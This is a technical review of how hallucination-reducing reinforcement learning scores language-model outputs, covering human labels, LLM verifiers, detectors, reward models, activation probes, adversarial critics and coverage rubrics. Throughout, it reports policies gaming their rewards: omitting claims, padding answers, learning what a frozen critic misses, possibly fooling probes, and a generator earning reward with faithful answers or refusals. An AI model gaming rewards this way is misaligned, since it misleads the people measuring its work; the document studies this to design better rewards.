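Human checking is too expensive for scoring responses during training. Tian and colleagues reported a cost of $2,000 for 505 biographies, or about $4 each. At that price, scoring eight responses to each of 32 prompts would cost about $1,000 per training step. A run of 140 steps, the length Wang and colleagues used, would cost about $140,000.

Developers pay people to label a fixed set of texts, then use the labels to train or test an automatic labeller. In RAGTruth, a large dataset used in the BALTO experiments, people marked the hallucinated spans in 15,090 training responses and 2,700 test responses.

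Human labels contain errors too. Wu, Hu and colleagues found that annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *SOPO* when they trained a detector on RAGTruth. They stopped correcting the detector's answer once its overlap with the human spans reached an F1 score of 0.6, because pushing for a perfect match could teach the detector the annotators' inconsistencies.

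Measuring an automatic labeller takes far fewer human checks than training one. If about 80% of its flags are right, checking around 250 flagged claims estimates that share to within about five percentage points. Humans also need to check claims the labeller passed, to find the hallucinations it missed.

### Language-model verifiers

A language model can check a response in seconds, but its error rate varies a lot with the model and the task. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, tested several on RAGTruth, where the verifier has the source document and must decide whether a response contains any hallucination. The last row of the table comes from Dong and colleagues, who used the same test set:

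| Verifier | Flagged responses that contain a hallucination | Hallucinated responses that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 54% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 68% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 64% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on human labels | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with SOPO | 88% | 82% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current general-purpose models probably do better. But a small specialized detector can match them. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 such tests, the 8-billion-parameter detector FaithLens has an average F1 score of 86.4, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2. A small detector also needs much less compute to run at every training step.

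The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o with reasoning was right 84% of the time when it flagged a description of structured data, but only 51% of the time when it flagged an answer to a question. Part of the gap is probably because hallucinations are more common in some tasks than in others, an effect that also matters during training.

Finding the false words in a response is harder than deciding whether it contains any. Dong and colleagues' trained detector has an F1 score of 84.8 for whole responses but only 63.3 for spans. It found 60% of the text that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, and 67% of the text it marked was also marked by them. GPT-5 found 71% of the annotators' text, but they had marked only 31% of the text it marked. Some of the detector's advantage over GPT-5 may come from learning where RAGTruth's annotators tend to start and end a span, which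 wouldn't help much with other data.

Reinforcement learning on spans is difficult because the reward is very sensitive to small boundary errors. If the true span is only a few words long, moving a boundary by one token can reduce the score from 1.0 to 0.2. On hard examples every attempt may score zero, which gives GRPO no learning signal. In SOPO, a larger model analyses the detector's failed reasoning step by step and generates a guiding question that doesn't give away the answer. The detector then tries again, and the reward shrinks with each extra turn. This raised the span score from 60.2 with plain GRPO to 63.3 and increased training compute by about 19%. When the hints were allowed to reveal the answer, the score was 61.7. Once trained, the detector runs without hints.

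Li and colleagues measured the verifier behind BALTO in more detail. People checked its work on 90 responses, 30 from each dataset:

| Stage | Output that was right | Correct items that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Marking the false tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The last row covers only claims that the verifier correctly judged to be hallucinated. If errors at the three stages are independent, the verifier catches about 74% of the false tokens, and about 77% of the tokens it marks are false. The weakest figure is for judging, where nearly one in five of the claims it called hallucinated were not.

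### How much do wrong labels matter?

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors directly, by adding random ones to BALTO's training labels. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions, with the same measures as before:

| Labels | Faithful | As many claims | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO's own | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
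| 20% of correct tokens marked false | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

False alarms did much more damage than misses. Training with false alarms left the Q-Score slightly below the untrained model's 34.6. The share of faithful responses still more than doubled, but the model stated much less.

However, the two kinds of noise produce different numbers of wrong labels at the same rate. In the 100-token response with 3 false tokens and 30 correct ones, marking 20% of the correct tokens as false creates six wrong penalties, twice the number of real errors. Missing 20% of the false tokens removes 0.6 of a penalty on average. Each miss may therefore have done more harm than each false alarm. Rates are still the useful comparison for choosing a verifier, because a verifier checks far more true claims than false ones and so has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

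The added errors were also random, whereas a real verifier tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of claim. Random errors partly cancel out over a training run, but consistent ones don't, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever the verifier overlooks.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of verifier can change the result of a training run. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to extract and check claims. Training gave worse results in preliminary experiments with Gemini-Flash, a small Google model. They describe GPT-OSS-120B as the stricter and more effective judge when there is a reference text, even though it also hallucinates. They didn't compare judges systematically and give no figures for the difference.

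This need not conflict with Li and colleagues' test, even though a stricter judge should raise more false alarms. Gemini-Flash may have made more false alarms and more misses, and the rewards also differ. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if every claim passes, so a response that should get nothing can get the full reward after a single miss.

### Object detectors

For captions, an object detector can replace human lists of what each image contains. This takes very little compute because the images don't change during training, so the detector runs once on each image and every caption of that image can be compared with the same list.

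The detector's misses and false detections then distort the reward. In the photo of the person, skis, backpack and dog, suppose the detector misses the backpack. A caption that names all four objects now has a precision of 3/4, while one that leaves out the backpack has a precision and coverage of 1. The policy learns to leave out objects the detector misses. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, a caption gains coverage by naming it.

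Nguyen and colleagues took their object lists from the datasets' annotations in their main experiments. Training reduced the share of InstructBLIP's captions with a hallucinated object from 59.1% to 17.8%. When they instead used detectors from the widely used YOLO family, the share fell to 22.3% or 25.5%, depending on the detector. Detector labels therefore preserved 81% to 89% of the improvement.

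The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The detectors were trained on MSCOCO, which also supplied the test photos, and they recognize exactly the 80 categories that the test counts. For practical use, Nguyen and colleagues recommend detectors without a fixed list of categories. They also trained each model only once, so the difference between the two detectors could be due to chance.

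### Reward models that hallucinate

A learned reward model is fast because it scores a text without looking anything up, but like any language model it can be wrong about facts it hasn't learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of these errors in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

Their explanation starts from fine-tuning. When a training example concerns something the model already knows, it can learn to connect the question with the right answer. When the example is unfamiliar, it can't, so the best it can do is to find one answer that does reasonably well across all the unfamiliar examples:

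$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{unf}}}L(P,s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the label or reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the training loss. The model's blind guess doesn't depend on the question, and the model falls back on it when later inputs are unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. When tested on new questions, the model favoured the right answer if the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved closer to an even split between B and C.

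Reward models behaved the same way. They gave unfamiliar answers high scores, true or not, if the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all correct answers, and low scores if those examples were all wrong.

A reward model that overestimates how likely claims are to be true is dangerous. Suppose a true claim earns +2 and a false one −3, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Making a claim then has a positive expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. An obscure detail with a 30% chance has an expected reward of −1.5, so the policy should leave it out. A reward model that estimates the chance at 80% predicts +1.0 and encourages the policy to invent more such details. One that estimates it at 20% predicts −2.0, which is also wrong but still teaches the policy to leave the detail out.

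To get a reward model that errs on the low side, which they call conservative, Kang and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to do the task, for example to write biographies.
2. Let it generate responses to a set of prompts.
3. Label these responses with an accurate but slow method, here FActScore.
4. Train the reward model on them, starting from the same pretrained model.

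When the generator writes about facts it hasn't learned, most of what it writes is false. The reward model starts out having learned the same facts, so those responses are unfamiliar to it too. Most of the unfamiliar examples it trains on therefore have low rewards, and it learns to give unfamiliar responses a low score by default.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on responses by GPT-3.5. These included true statements beyond Llama-2 7B's knowledge, which the reward model couldn't identify as true. On unfamiliar topics, this reward model greatly overestimated the quality of text, while the conservative one did not. They then trained one policy with each reward model to write biographies and plot summaries. Both policies produced about as many true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. For example,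 when asked about the film *The Whales of August*, it wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine, while the model without reinforcement learning added the wrong town and a wrong name for one of the sisters.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of conservatism, because the conservative reward model was also trained on text much like the text it later scored, which would help any reward model. Under either explanation, it is better to train the reward model on the generator's output than on answers from a stronger model. Li, Wang and colleagues did something similar when they trained their small claim scorer on claims from the starting model.

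Kang and colleagues' argument implies that misses are worse than false alarms, but false alarms did more harm in the BALTO test. The two are compatible because they concern different errors. When a miss is random, most errors of the same type are still penalized. But a reward model that overrates everything unfamiliar rewards the claims that the policy is most likely to get wrong.

Speed was a major reason to use a reward model here, since Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to run during training. The case for a reward model is weaker now that checks can take under five seconds.

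### Probes on the model's own activations

Language models often represent internally whether a statement is likely to be true, even when they go on to state something unlikely. A probe is a small classifier that reads this information from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the company Goodfire, that uses probes as the reward.

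They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the checkable claims and judged each with a web search. The probes learned to reproduce Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations. Training then works as follows:

1. One probe marks the spans of a response that contain claims.
2. A second estimates the probability that each span is a hallucination.
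3. If this is high, the policy has to decide, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short text that does so.
4. A third or fourth probe scores this text, depending on whether it is a retraction or a correction.
5. The reward is the product of the probe's score and two further scores, for being readable and staying on topic, which the original Gemma model provides.

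The reward is a product of three factors, so a correction that fails on any one of them gets almost no reward. Scoring a correction with the probes costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points come from the policy itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which makes the rest of the response more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections resolving the errors they address. The system also generated 32 candidates for each correction and used the probes to choose the best. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Anyone using the trained model without the probes should therefore expect a reduction closer to 10%.

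The probes also learned only from Gemini's labels, so they reproduce its mistakes and add their own. Prasad and colleagues chose them by how well they ranked true and false cases, and checked that a predicted probability of, say, 70% was right about 70% of the time. Both are good tests of a probe on existing text, but they don't show whether it stays accurate once a policy trains against it.

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could be used to predict almost perfectly whether the model's solutions were correct. When they included the probe's score in the reward, performance collapsed.

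As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues trained the policy using probes that read the activations of the original, frozen Gemma model as it processes the policy's text, rather than the policy's own activations. If a probe reads the policy's activations, training can alter them until the probe gives a high score, without improving the text. Because the Gemma model is frozen, the policy can influence the score only through what it writes. It could still find wording that fools the probe, as it could with any other learned reward.

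### Why false alarms take over as the model improves

A verifier with constant error rates becomes less reliable as the policy gets better. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are false, $r$ the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the verifier catches 92% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. Li and colleagues' measurements would fit such a verifier if about a fifth of the claims in their sample were false. For every 100 claims, it flags:

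| False claims per 100 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 82% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |

When the policy cuts its errors from 10 to 2 per 100 claims, penalties for false claims fall by four fifths and penalties for true claims rise slightly. Nearly three quarters of the penalties then fall on true claims. These claims are unlikely to be a random sample, because the true claims flagged by a verifier that relies on search are mostly ones that are hard to find.

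GRPO can magnify a verifier's errors. Suppose four responses contain 20 claims each, all of them true, and the verifier wrongly flags one claim in the first response. If the reward is the share of supported claims, the responses score 0.95, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.7 for the first response and +0.6 for the others, as if they differed greatly in quality. Without the division, the advantages are about −0.04 and +0.01, which makes the mistake nearly harmless.

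All-or-nothing rewards also encourage the policy to make fewer claims, even when everything it says is true. If false alarms are independent and affect 5% of true claims, a response with 20 true claims passes only 36% of the time, while one with 5 passes 77% of the time.

Checking flagged claims a second time can filter out false alarms with little extra work, since the verifier flags only about 7 claims in 100 when 2 in 100 are false. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 87% of the claims flagged twice would be false, and the share of false claims caught would fall from 92% to 85%. In practice, two language models often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. It also helps to measure the false-alarm rate again during training, on the policy's latest output, and to stop training when most of the flags are wrong.

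### Checking only the most suspicious claim

Another solution is to check the facts that are likely to be wrong. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the critic, to read each response and pick out one fact that is probably wrong. FActScore then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the fact passes the check or isn't in the response, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results with DPO.

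With $s$ for the prompt, $a$ for the response and $c$ for the chosen claim, the generator $\pi_g$ and the critic $\pi_c$ compete over the same quantity:

$$\max_{\pi_g}\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

$R$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect critic would find an error whenever there was one, so a single check would give the same result as an all-or-nothing reward that checks every claim.

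Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared this with FactTune, which checks everything, and with ArmoRM, a general reward model that checks nothing. Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, with 120 people for training and 50 others for testing:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0 |
| FactTune | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
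| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune for a similar result, with slightly fewer errors and slightly fewer correct facts. This count excludes running the critic, which is as large as the generator and has to read every response. The saving is therefore greatest when each check is expensive, as when it requires a paid search.

The critic also eases the problem of rare errors. In the experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, about 40% of the facts the critic picked late in training were wrong, compared with 18% of all the facts in the final biographies. About 92% of the flags from the verifier in the example above would be right if 40% of the checked claims were false, versus about 80% if 18% were false.

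The method needs accurate verdicts, however well the claims are chosen. In a further test with Qwen3-4B, Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the verdicts with random ones, and the generator ended up slightly worse than before training, with 12.8 wrong facts per biography instead of 12.1.

In the other test, they froze the critic. The generator soon learned what this critic tended to pick, and about 81% of the critic's picks were true. The final share of correct facts was 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the generator had partly avoided the critic by writing less, and its biographies contained only 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training.

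Early in training, a learning critic often picks out minor errors or flags things that aren't errors, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before it began to rise. Training the critic for a while before training the generator might avoid this.

### Retraining the detector as the generator changes

Yang and colleagues use the same kind of contest to improve the detector. Their generator is not the model that anyone wants to make truthful. Its job is to write hallucinations that are hard to detect, which then serve as training examples. For each one, the detector makes ten attempts, and the generator's reward depends on the share $a$ that succeed:

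$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0\\ 1-a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The generator gets a reward of 0.7 for a hallucination that the detector catches three times out of ten. It gets no reward for one that the detector never catches, because the detector couldn't learn from an example it always gets wrong. After a round of generator training, the generator stays fixed while the detector trains on the generator's hallucinations, mixed with faithful answers, and then the cycle repeats.

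The detector built on Qwen3-4B improved from an average score of 82.5 on LLM-AggreFact to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With the same amount of reinforcement learning but a generator that never changed, it reached 83.3 after the first round and then fell to 73.6 after the second. Repeatedly training a detector on the same supply of synthetic errors can therefore make it much worse than it was at the start, so builders should test it on human-labelled data after every round.

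The easiest way for the generator to game this reward was to write a perfectly faithful answer. The detector rarely flagged such an answer as hallucinated, so the generator earned a high reward for an example with the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the reward only if the text lacked the known correct answer to the question or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began producing refusals and empty answers, which also lack the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty of −1 for those.

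Yang and colleagues inspected only ten supposed hallucinations from each version. None was real without the two conditions for earning the reward, while nine were real with all the safeguards. Nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate between about 55% and nearly 100%. If the rate were 70%, almost a third of the examples labelled as hallucinations would teach the detector to raise false alarms.

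## When the model says less: omission and rewards for coverage

A reward that only penalizes errors encourages a model to omit claims, even if every label is right. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise, then averages 0.9 for an answer with one claim, 0.35 for ten claims and 0.12 for twenty. The model can raise its average reward about sevenfold by writing one claim instead of twenty, even though its claims are no more accurate.

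The share of supported claims looks safer, because in this example it averages 0.9 at any length. But a model is surer of some facts than of others. Suppose it has ten facts to offer on a subject, and its chance of being right falls in even steps from 98% for the surest to 62% for the least sure. The expected rewards are then:

| Rule | Surest fact only | Surest six | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported, $F/T$ | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
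| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 if every claim is supported | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Correct facts the reader gets | 1.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The share of claims that are supported is highest for a single claim, since every further claim lowers the average. Adding 1 to the denominator, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do, raises the highest-scoring length to six claims. Training can shorten answers gradually, because the shorter answers in any group of samples score higher on average and each update makes answers like them more likely.

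### Counting the objects a caption leaves out

For captions, the remedy is fairly simple because a list of the image's objects exists. Take an image with ten objects. One caption names eight objects and gets six right, so its precision is 0.75 and its coverage 0.60. Another names two and gets both right, for a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.20. A precision reward favours the second caption, although the first tells the reader three times as much. The Object Consistency Score that Nguyen and colleagues use instead is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

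$$\text{OCS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{coverage}}{\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}=\frac{2\,|\hat O\cap O|}{|\hat O|+|O|}$$

The first caption scores 12/18, or 0.67, and the second 4/12, or 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with each reward:

| Reward | Precision | Coverage | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
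| CHAIR (precision only) | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Object Consistency Score | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With CHAIR as the reward, the model reached high precision by leaving out most of what was in the picture. With the Object Consistency Score, precision was half a point lower, but the model kept nearly all the coverage. This reward also worked better than hand-written prompts that warned the model against inventing objects. Those prompts reduced the share of flawed captions only to 45.1%, and coverage fell to 63.1%.

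The study's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 41%", is in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 70%. (The baseline is 59.1% in one table and 60.9% in another, apparently because the prompts differed.)

The captions still became shorter, from an average of 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of speculative and redundant text. They may be right, but coverage counts only objects, so it can't show whether the missing 29 tokens included correct colours, actions or background. The discount factor, which favours shorter captions, may also have contributed. Like CHAIR, the score doesn't measure whether a caption describes its objects correctly. One published caption from the trained model has zebras "standing on top of each other", which counts as a correct mention of zebras.

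InstructBLIP dates from 2023. With only one training run per model, the half-point difference in precision could be chance, but the 50-point gap in coverage almost certainly isn't. Training a second model, LLaVA, reduced the hallucination rate by about as much, from 62.7% to 22.2%.

An F1 reward also encourages some guessing. Naming one more object raises the expected score whenever the chance that the object is present exceeds half the current score. A caption with the trained model's average precision and coverage scores 0.80, so naming an object pays if it has more than a 40% chance of being there. If that is too lenient, the general form of the score has a setting for it:

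$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{coverage}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 gives precision more weight. With $\beta=0.5$, the same caption would gain only from objects with more than a 70% chance of being present.

### Shorter answers to open questions

Text rewards usually have no such list, and the answers shrink. Wang and colleagues saw this with their all-or-nothing reward. The table shows results before and after training, for the version that also checked a summary of the reasoning. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct:

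| Model and test | Fully correct answers | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied documents | 47% → 79% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38% → 73% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5% → 44% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| MiMo-7B, supplied documents | 35% → 79% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32% → 52% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
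| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1% → 10% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |

The number of claims fell in all six cases, but the amount of correct information lost varied. On biographies, most of the original claims were false, so the shorter answers lost little or no correct information. On questions about a supplied document, about 85% of the original claims were correct, and MiMo-7B's answers lost 8.8 claims on average, about 7 of which were correct.

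This happened even though the reward already included a penalty for thin answers. A judge rated how informative each answer was, and the reward dropped by 0.2 if the answer was sufficient but added nothing more. Rich answers had no penalty. The penalty was too weak to offset the risk of adding claims. If each claim is 90% reliable, a one-claim answer gets an average reward of $0.9-0.2=0.7$, while a rich answer with ten claims gets $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. More detail raises the average reward only if it lowers the chance of a perfect answer by less than 20 percentage points.

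Wang and colleagues then tried two stronger remedies. The first gave a reward when a judge rated the trained model's answer more informative than the untrained model's, regardless of accuracy. It hardly raised the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers anyway because the untrained model's contained so many hallucinations. The second remedy rewarded the number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, up to 1. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests, which isn't surprising, since a false claim counted as much as a true one.

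When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on precision alone, the number of correct claims did not fall. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran their method with a tenth of the published training and found a small loss, from 12.1 to 10.9 supported claims in biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 in answers to general questions. In that comparison, responses shrank most under FAITH, a method for short factual questions. It first fine-tunes the model on bare gold answers and then rewards any response that appears within the gold answer. After this training, the model responded to requests for long answers with a single word.

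### Writing a checklist for each question

A language model can write the missing list. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, a follow-up by largely the same team, gave each question a rubric, which is a checklist of the points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted one, and GPT-OSS-120B merged the drafts into a single list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. A judge then marks each point as covered or missing. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

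$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2ex] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

so optional points count only once the required ones are complete. Let $G$ be 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. They compared five rewards, each on two models:

- grounding only: $G$;
- grounding with general signals: $G+0.1\ln(1+F)+0.1R_{\text{rel}}$, where $F$ is the number of supported sentences and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's;
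- grounding and rubric: $0.5G+0.5C$;
- all three: $0.5G+0.4C+0.1R_{\text{rel}}$;
- rubric only: $C$.

The first three columns of results are averages over four factuality tests. The last two cover tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench tests learning from context, and judges score the answers with checklists. The creative writing column shows the share of comparisons won against a fixed model.

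| Model and reward | Fully grounded | Rubric coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| With general signals | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding and rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| All three | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
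| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| With general signals | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Grounding and rubric | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| All three | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

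Training for grounding alone roughly halved Qwen's win rate in creative writing, where there is nothing to ground, and cut DeepSeek's by about two thirds. The tendency to say less evidently carried over to other tasks, even though these runs gave very short answers a fixed penalty of −0.2. Wang and colleagues had added the penalty because answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs on the DeepSeek model.

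When the rubric was the only reward, the share of Qwen's answers that were fully grounded fell from 44% to 25% on questions with a supplied document, and from 15% to 3% on biographies written from a reference text. Part of this drop comes from the measure, which fails an answer for a single unsupported claim. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, a 21.4% pass rate with 16 claims would imply that 91% of claims were supported, and a 9.7% pass rate with 36 claims would imply 94%. This calculation is rough and compares very different tests, but it agrees with the training curves, in which the share of supported claims changed much less than the share of fully grounded answers. The longer answers contain more errors in total, but their individual sentences aren't necessarily less accurate.

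Some of the published figures may be unreliable. On biographies written without a reference, the untrained Qwen is reported to cover 39% of the rubric, while every trained version covers less than 5% and the untrained DeepSeek model covers 5%. The 39% looks like a mistake. Without that test, training for grounding alone lowers Qwen's coverage from 48% to 43%, a much smaller loss than the table shows, and adding the general signals raises it to about 54%. In the detailed results for DeepSeek, the rows for "grounding only" and "with general signals" are swapped, and the combined reward is listed at 45% fully grounded instead of 38%. Both of the swapped rows show a large loss of coverage, so the swap doesn't change the main finding.

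For both models, only the combination of all three signals improved on the untrained model in grounding and on both unrelated tasks. Adding the scores together changes the incentive. Suppose a rubric has five required and two optional points. A safe answer that covers one required point earns $0.5+0.4\times0.16$, or about 0.56, leaving out the preference term. A full answer that covers all five required points and one optional one earns 0.86 if it is free of errors and 0.36 if it isn't. The full answer therefore has the higher expected reward if its chance of being free of errors is above 41%. With grounding as the only reward, it would have to be as likely to be free of errors as the safe one.

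This doesn't prove that rubrics are better than simpler measures of detail. In the reward with general signals, going from 5 to 20 supported sentences adds only 0.125, while a single unsupported sentence subtracts 1. The rubric received 40% or 50% of the total weight, and a count of supported sentences might have done better with that much weight. CL-bench uses checklists, as the rubric training does, so the gains in creative writing are more convincing evidence that the benefits carry over.

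### A checklist of what the model already knows

A rubric from a stronger model may include facts that the policy never learned and can only cover by guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this in their method, KLCF, by building the checklist from the starting model's own answers. They take the supported claims from the eight sampled answers used to train their small reward model, then remove duplicates and unimportant claims. For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced about 38 supported claims per question to 11.

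During training, another small model compares each answer with the list and labels every item as consistent, contradicted or missing. With $N_c$, $N_x$ and $N_m$ for the three counts, the two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x}$$

The list says nothing about claims that aren't on it, so a third reward, for truthfulness, averages the reward model's scores for all the claims in the answer. The total also includes small terms for general quality and format, and a penalty on answers longer than 850 tokens. The table gives results for different weights on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Supported claims count up to a maximum of 32 per answer, and the win rate is against the untrained model on LongFact:

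| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2 | 43.5% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 21.7 | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 21.8 | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 13.9 | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 11.8 | 72.4% | 36.8% |

When only truthfulness was rewarded, the answers lost nearly half of their supported claims. The precision half of the checklist didn't prevent this, because an answer can score perfectly on it by mentioning only one item. Once recall had a quarter of the weight, the loss disappeared, and the share of supported claims still rose by 12 points. The win rates probably overstate the gain in quality, because the judge had to consider comprehensiveness and responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training.

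Rewarding a plain count of claims gave much of the same benefit as the checklist. Li, Wang and colleagues also started from a version of the 14B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Training it on FActScore alone raised the share of supported claims from 53% to 65% but lowered their number from 16.1 to 15.1. When they added a reward for the number of claims, the model made 19.7 supported claims, and 57% of its claims were supported. With their checklist, the figures were 21.2 and 60%. The checklist was clearly but not hugely better on both measures, and the count did far better here than the claim ratio did in Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

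Preparing the checklist and the reward models takes about 20 hours in total. The checklist's main limit, which is deliberate, is that the policy learns no new facts. It learns to state what the starting model could already state on at least one of eight attempts.

### Coverage rewards invite padding

A checklist can cause the opposite problem, because a coverage score doesn't penalize extra text. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with rubric coverage as the reward. Coverage soon levelled off, but the answers kept getting longer and less accurate. By the end, GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers in only 10.6% of comparisons. Rubric-only training raised win rates in creative writing, so whether judges like the extra material seems to depend on the task, and errors matter more in medical answers.

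Their remedy, FORK, adds a measure of precision, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. A grader matches sentences to rubric points. Each point has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally, so three sentences that make the same recommendation get a third each. The grader then sets a threshold, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. The reward is the $F_\beta$ score of this precision and rubric coverage.

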